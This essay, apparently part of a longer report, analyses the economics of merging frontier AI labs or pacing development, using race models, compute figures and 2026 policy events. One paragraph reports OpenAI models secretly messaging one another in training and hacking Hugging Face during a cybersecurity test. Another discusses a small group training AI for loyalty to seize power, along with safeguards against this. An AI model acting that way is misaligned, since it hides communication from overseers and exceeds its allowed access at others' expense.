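At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8% of US output, equivalent to $244 billion a year when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. They estimated that three years of such spending could support a training run of up to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They assumed that 80% of the money would go to hardware, that performance per dollar would improve by 30% a year, and that the project would use all its chips for a single 100-day run at 40% utilization.

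Berg and Ho describe this as about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but by their own figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is about 5,700 times. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates and is much closer to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. They conclude that a national project could reach this scale about two years early.

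They probably underestimated the electricity the project would need. The second estimate involves 27 million H100e, which they calculate would use 7.4 gigawatts. They appear to have multiplied the chips' power use by the 40% utilization rate, but a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its full power. Without that step, the figure would be 18.5 gigawatts. If each H100e needed as much power as in OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025, the total would be about 29 gigawatts, although newer chips need less power for the same work.

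Private spending has passed the Apollo level. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.2 trillion, compared with $732 billion for three years of Apollo-scale spending, although much of the equipment they buy is not used for AI research. A government could therefore get enough compute for a huge training run by taking over existing hardware. If it instead tried to buy another $244 billion of equipment each year, much of the money would initially go toward higher prices, because memory and other parts are already scarce.

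Berg and Ho also considered consolidation without extra money. They estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. At the end of 2025, the five largest labs together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold increase equals nine to eleven months of growth, which is similar to Berg and Ho's estimate.

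If the five labs had put all their chips into one 100-day run, they could have done about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments during the run. They would also have needed time beforehand for smaller test runs, which Berg and Ho consider a serious obstacle to scaling up quickly.

The gain in capability would be smaller than the gain in scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 3.5 times as much compute would add about 3 to 6 points. Frontier models have recently gained that much in two to five months.

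### Five labs or one?

Pooling research could help more than a single giant training run. Suppose the pace of discovery is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.5 (a research elasticity of 0.5). Five labs each have one unit of research compute and learn nothing from one another, so each moves at a pace of 1. If they merge, the joint project has five units and moves at a pace of 5^0.5, or about 2.24. It can do two years of one lab's research in less than 11 months. It could instead keep the old pace with one unit, which would save 80% of the labs' combined research compute.

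Labs do learn from one another, though. Let s be the share of each rival's research that a lab already benefits from, through publications, new employees or the rival's products. Each of the five labs then has the equivalent of 1 + 4s units. With an elasticity of λ, merging multiplies the pace by

(5/(1 + 4s))^λ

| Share of rivals' research already learned (s) | Pace after merging, λ = 0.25 | Pace after merging, λ = 0.5 | Pace after merging, λ = 1 | Combined compute needed to keep the old pace |
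|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 2.24 | 5.00 | 20% |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

A joint project keeps the old pace as long as it has the equivalent of 1 + 4s units, whatever the elasticity, so the elasticity doesn't affect how much pooling saves. The claim that pooling saves resources therefore needs fewer assumptions than the claim that it speeds progress, which depends heavily on the elasticity.

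Merging would speed up research less if the labs were of different sizes than if they were equal, because the largest already has more than a fifth of the compute. If the five labs' research compute is proportional to their total compute at the end of 2025, merging would make research 1.88 times as fast as OpenAI's alone when s is zero, compared with 2.24 times for equal labs. When s is 50%, the gain would be 25% instead of 29%.

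Nobody has measured s, but labs match each other's models quickly, which suggests that it is well above zero. If it is between 50% and 75%, merging five equal labs would raise the pace by 12–29% at an elasticity of 0.5. The formula assumes that research is either shared immediately or kept secret forever, but many discoveries reach rivals after a delay. Suppose every discovery reached every lab after four months. A joint project would get each one immediately, so it would gain a lead of up to four months over where the separate labs would have been, then advance at about the same pace. However, labs rarely learn about each other's failed experiments, so a merger would probably also bring some lasting increase in pace.

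### Could it avoid bureaucracy?

All these gains assume the joint project would be as well run as the labs it replaced. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson warn that it would probably be more bureaucratic. The last column of the table shows how much of its compute the project could waste and still match the labs' old pace. It could waste 40% if labs already learn half of each other's research, but only 20% if they learn three-quarters.

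Merging would also take time. Suppose research runs at half the old pace for a year while the labs combine their teams and software, and at 1.29 times the old pace after that. The project would need about 2.7 years from the start of the merger to catch up with where separate labs would have been. So a merger would be a poor way to speed up AI over the next year or two, even if it worked well eventually.

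Europe's experience supports the concern about delay. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But the EU didn't open its call for bids until the end of July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed by then (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). By comparison, xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months.

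Designers of joint projects have tried to address this problem. The International Center for Future Generations would give program directors wide freedom to choose research and assemble teams, as the US defense research agency DARPA does. MacAskill would leave development to an existing lab. Governments can also do some things faster than companies. Berg and Ho note that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders for power equipment, and MacAskill suggests that governments could waive planning rules or guarantee chip purchases years ahead. These powers would help most if electricity or construction were slowing AI development, but would do little to help researchers agree on which experiment to run.

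### Fewer independent attempts

A merged project might also miss good ideas that one of several labs would have tried. Suppose an unusual training method would work, but each lab's leaders have only a 40% chance of backing it. If five labs decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will try it, compared with 40% if one group of managers decides for everybody. A project that discovers ordinary improvements 29% faster could still fall behind if it misses a few very large ones.

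But labs don't decide independently, and competition already pushes them toward similar projects. If all five would make the same decision, a merger would lose nothing in this example.

A joint project could also fund several approaches at once, as the atomic bomb program did. The proposed European "CERN for AI" would run several ambitious lines of research in parallel. But the largest training runs would still compete for the same chips, so someone would have to choose among them, and a team whose idea was rejected could not take it to another lab.

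### Would the money still come?

Competition between labs may have attracted much of the capital that a joint project would hope to use more efficiently. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), investors were willing to value Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026. A joint project might attract much less, because investors would have no chance to own the winner.

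The last column of the table also shows how much funding the project could lose. When s is 50%, the project needs 60% of the five labs' combined research compute to keep the old pace. If investors and governments provided half as much funding as the separate labs had, research would be about 9% slower at an elasticity of 0.5. When s is zero, the project could lose up to 80% of the funding without slowing down.

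Government money could fill the gap if politicians were willing to spend it. An Apollo-scale budget would be about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were likely to spend on compute in 2026. The proposed budget for a "CERN for AI" is much smaller, about €11 billion a year. The cost of the largest training run is also growing quickly, and MacAskill expects it to reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. He doubts that governments would easily agree to put that much into one project.

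A joint project could still attract private investors if it sold shares and had a monopoly. MacAskill's plan includes both, with up to 23% of the shares available to companies, individuals and countries that join later. Investors might pay more for a share of a monopoly than for a share of one of five competing labs. But they would expect high profits in return, which customers would pay for through higher prices.

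A monopoly would also have less reason to improve its products. Its managers could offer bonuses for good results, but they would have to decide which results to reward. Customers now do much of that by switching between labs. This matters less if the project has a strong foreign rival, and hardly at all in the European and Oxford designs, where the project would still compete with American labs.

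### How would China respond?

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a merger of Western labs might prompt China to merge its own. The effect on the West's lead would depend on which side gained more. Suppose American labs already learn half of one another's research and Chinese labs, which publish more, learn three-quarters. At an elasticity of 0.5, two years of merged work would produce as much progress as 31 months at the old pace in the United States and 27 in China. The American lead would grow by about four months of progress.

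China could gain more than this calculation suggests. Each of its labs has so little compute that pooling their chips could allow training runs too large for any one of them. Hadshar and Davidson also think China might centralize more quickly and efficiently. If both countries gained 29%, each would finish two years of research more than five months early, and their relative positions would hardly change. People who want faster progress might welcome that, but it would be a poor result for anyone who supported the merger to get further ahead of China.

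A merger could also provoke China into slowing the project down. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of many advanced chips. China might also try harder to steal the project's models. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but its models would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether theft would become more or less likely overall.

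### Too much power in one place

Even a fast and efficient project might be a bad idea if it gave a few people control over very powerful AI. Hadshar and Davidson think that centralization would probably do more harm than good for this reason, though they stress that they are very uncertain. When several labs are near the frontier, each has experts who can recognize misconduct at the others and a reason to expose it. A single project would lack that check, and it could keep its best systems for itself and the government it worked with. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and use it to seize power.

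*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), one of several works that suggest internal safeguards, recommends having separate teams estimate and manage the risk of catastrophe, and preparing responses to threats such as stolen models and internal power grabs. MacAskill relies more on rivalry between governments. In his proposal, half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centers. Each country would also hold part of an encrypted model, so that no country could use it alone.

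Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules could fully replace competitors. A lab that treats customers badly loses business to its rivals, but a government can change or ignore a rule that limits its own project. They suggest giving the project a narrower role. It could do only pretraining and safety tests, then give several private companies access to models close to its best. Those companies would fine-tune the models and compete to sell them.

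This division would keep part of the saving from a full merger. Pretraining took 49% of the compute used to develop Olmo 3, including experiments. If five developers with similar budgets each did the same pretraining work, doing it once would save 39% of their total development compute. Frontier labs would probably save less, because they now devote so much effort to reinforcement learning, which each company would still do separately. They would also lose the freedom to design a base model for their own chips, data and customers.

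The project would still have a lot of power, because it would own the strongest base models and decide when others could use them. It would also need to do some further training on these models to test what they could do. If it trained them to do AI research, it would have highly capable agents of its own, and outsiders would need to inspect its work closely to check that it used them only for permitted tasks.

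## Would development in agreed stages waste less?

Pooling is meant to get more progress from the same resources, and it would usually bring powerful AI sooner. In staged development, labs instead advance in agreed steps or at an agreed pace, more slowly than they could. This might still save resources, because a given model gets cheaper to develop over time. But most people who propose staged development care more about safety than cost.

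### What a year's delay saves

New training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A lab that could train a model for $3 billion today could therefore train an equally good one for about $1 billion next year.

In exchange, everyone goes without the model for a year. If it would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, waiting one year saves $2 billion and gives up $1 billion. Waiting a second year would save only another $0.67 billion and give up another $1 billion, so the lab should stop waiting after the first. A threefold yearly fall in cost is almost 9% a month, so waiting another month is worthwhile only if the model currently costs more than about 11 months of its benefits.

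The threefold figure is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all roughly three- or fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate for the yearly reduction in compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached.

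| Yearly fall in cost | Saved by waiting one year | Waiting pays while the model costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 18 months of benefits |
| Threefold | 67% | 11 months of benefits |
| Tenfold | 90% | 6 months of benefits |
| Fiftyfold | 98% | 4 months of benefits |

A single frontier lab has little reason to delay development. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute for 2026 goes to development, doing the same work a year later would save about $17 billion. But *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. A lab that paused development for that year could have lost much of that increase, and some of its existing customers, to rivals.

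If all the labs waited together, customers would have no better model to switch to. Society would lose only the benefit of the newer models over existing ones. Nobody has measured that benefit, so it is unclear whether a joint delay would save more than society would lose.

### Why very long training runs lose

Waiting can also pay within a single project. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer that must finish training by a fixed date. An early start leaves more time, while a late start allows better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T does useful work in proportion to

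e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to a threefold yearly improvement in methods and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips. These give a g of about 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

For example, suppose a 12-month run does 12 units of useful work. A run of 8.6 months that ends on the same day does 12.8 units, because it starts later with better equipment and methods. An 18-month run does only 8.9 units. Missing the best length by a few months therefore loses little work, but a very long run wastes a lot of compute.

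Frontier labs' training runs are probably still shorter than the limit. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4.5 for three to five and a half months. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be more than a year earlier or later.

This argument gives little support for an agreement between labs. It sets a maximum length for a run but doesn't show that a four-month run should start later. Competition already enforces the limit, since a lab that started later will overtake one that trains for too long. The calculation also applies to developers that buy their chips. A lab that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity has an even stronger reason to wait and then train briefly on many more chips.

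### Who keeps the costs falling?

A company that waits a year for a cheaper model depends on other developers to find better methods during that year. If every lab waited, costs would fall more slowly.

They might fall much more slowly if better methods work mainly at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If this pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as labs train bigger models.

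Developers also need large runs to find out which ideas work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one test would be enough to measure a method whose benefit was the same at every scale, but a method whose benefit changes with scale needs tests at many scales. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones.

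Other improvements need less scale. Models got better in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers could keep improving their data during a pause in large training runs. But some of the best data comes from stronger models, so a long pause would eventually limit these improvements too.

Chips would probably improve during a pause too. If methods improved 1.5-fold in a year rather than threefold, the total saving, including the gain from better chips, would be 51% instead of 75%.

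Keeping up the full rate would still be expensive. If labs kept exploring as before and delayed only their final training runs by a year, they would save two-thirds of the cost of those runs. Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, so at that share the saving would be only about 6% of the total. Waiting is a good way for a follower to save money, but it would save the whole frontier much less unless labs also cut their research, which would lose some of the progress that makes waiting worthwhile.

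### A race that everyone can lose

The stronger case for stages is that fast development may be dangerous. In classic models of innovation races, competitors may spend too much, but everyone benefits when somebody makes the discovery. In 2026, three groups of economists published models in which the race can also end in a catastrophe that ruins every competitor, and in which cooperation means going slower.

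Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to use to make models more capable. Each lab also uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

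| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

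The difference between racing and a common rule comes from what each lab counts. Let N be the number of labs, r the monthly interest rate, k the advantage from arriving a month earlier and p the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)p

With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. A small cumulative hazard is roughly equal to the probability of catastrophe, so 0.01 means about a 1% chance. Under a common rule, labs would accept the same month for a reduction of just 0.0025. The first term is larger than r because each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. Most of the difference comes from the second term, which is the profit a lab hopes to take from the others by arriving first.

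This is why labs in Gan's model slow to the coordinated pace if they publish every capability finding immediately. Publication ends the contest to be first. It also lets each lab's research advance all the others, so each lab takes into account all the danger it adds. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some work private, and either practice would bring back part of the race. Foreign competitors could also use the published findings.

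Of Gan's two main figures, only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on several assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of k that makes racing labs spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still slow the labs, but it would lower the risk by only 21 percentage points instead of 69.

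The common rule also may not be best for the public. It maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out customers' gains from better AI and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe. Cheaper medicines or faster science would be reasons to take less than 69 months, and the risk of deaths outside the labs would be a reason to take longer.

The rule also doesn't save any chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. This growth lets labs finish while using only 0.06% of the compute for research and the rest for customers. In reality, investors might not pay for so many chips if models barely improved for years.

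Finally, delay helps only if people use the time to learn something useful. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, slowing down just exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

### Could labs slow down without a rule?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down by themselves. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time and see how far the other has got. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

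The firms always race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high. The leader then pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety while the follower catches up. Once they are level, both keep to a safe pace, unless they are already too far ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

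Profit alone may not be enough to make firms slow down for safety. Suppose that two firms' profits each grow 6% a year if both race and 3% if both slow down to keep pace with safety, and that the interest rate is 10%. For each dollar of current profit, slowing down is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or $14.30. Racing with a 2% yearly chance of disaster is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.02), or $16.70. If the chance is 5%, racing is worth $11.10. Both firms would therefore prefer to race at any risk below 3% a year, even though a disaster would also hurt people who own no shares in either company.

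Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between development and release makes cheating more attractive. Outsiders who can see a lab's internal models might therefore help an agreement last, even if they have no power to stop the lab.

In the third model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause harm (described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

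Firms may race even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose a firm has a one-in-three chance of winning a $60 billion prize, and there is a 20% chance that whoever wins causes a catastrophe, which would cost the firm $100 billion and leave no prize to collect. Its expected gain is $16 billion and its expected loss is $20 billion, a net loss of $4 billion. If it drops out while the others continue, it still faces the $20 billion expected loss but has no chance of the prize. The firm therefore does better by racing than by dropping out alone, though it would do better still if every firm stopped.

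Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's results suggest the effect may be modest. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop in risk is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

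Limiting compute does not always help either. In the Chicago and Vanderbilt economists' model, giving firms more resources can make them safer when there are only a few firms, because they then have enough to work on both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support. A public project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

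### The campaign to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs asked for something similar when they signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the statement, society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 1,300 people signed the statement, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

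An accident at OpenAI made the question more urgent. Several of its models had been able to leave messages for one another during months of training. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company noticed only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. If a lab can miss this in its own systems, a rival would find it even harder to check whether the lab was keeping an agreement.

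Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gave the sudden acceleration of AI since the summer as one of his two reasons. Amodei also thinks delay has drawbacks. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

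Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of the three steps in his plan was a commitment. Anthropic would give outside evaluators a desk, a badge, a laptop and access like its employees'. The other two steps were requests to the rest of the industry. The first step would at least make hidden progress easier to detect, which Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest matters. Within days, the heads of other large AI companies had added their support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

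### What the White House accord leaves out

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four layers of protection:

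- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, including in cybersecurity and biology
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audit results and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's own company signed less than three weeks after he had called for a slowdown.

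Audits could still make AI safer. Gan estimates that if they led every lab to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder in response. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the chance would be about 4%.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. A law that did only that would add enforcement but still let each lab choose its own speed.

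Amodei has since asked for laws that would do more than the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and governments. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The first three cover risk assessments, testing with audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The accord lacks the other two, which are a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and pacing the frontier more generally.

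### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

Their warning has a sound economic basis. Suppose that half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to development. A rule that halved every lab's development compute would save Anthropic about $2.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic would probably keep most of its customers, because its rivals would have no better models to offer. Its $0.6 billion operating loss would become a profit of almost $2 billion, even if nobody used the extra time to make AI safer.

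Gan's common rule is open to the same criticism, because the labs would choose it to maximize their joint profits after allowing for the risk. Gan accepts that the model can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, and distinguishes agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because a lab that faces no better rival can charge more without agreeing on prices with anyone.

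A lab could support a rule for honest reasons and still profit from it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms may want common limits because each is afraid to slow down alone. A lab's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Amodei's offer to let inspectors in is somewhat better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic has to accept the burden of inspection before anyone else agrees to slow down.

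The effect on smaller competitors would depend on who had to follow the rule. If it halved everyone's pace, the best open-weight models would trail the best closed models by eight months instead of four, and the leaders could charge premium prices for longer. If it applied only to the frontier labs, competitors who kept their usual pace would catch up in about eight months. They might take longer because they would have fewer new frontier models to learn from.

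A rule for the leaders alone would therefore do little to protect their profits, but it would also stop working as a safety measure once the followers caught up. Many followers are Chinese companies, which an American rule would not bind. To slow the frontier for longer, governments would have to include the followers and would then need another way to keep the leaders from overcharging customers.
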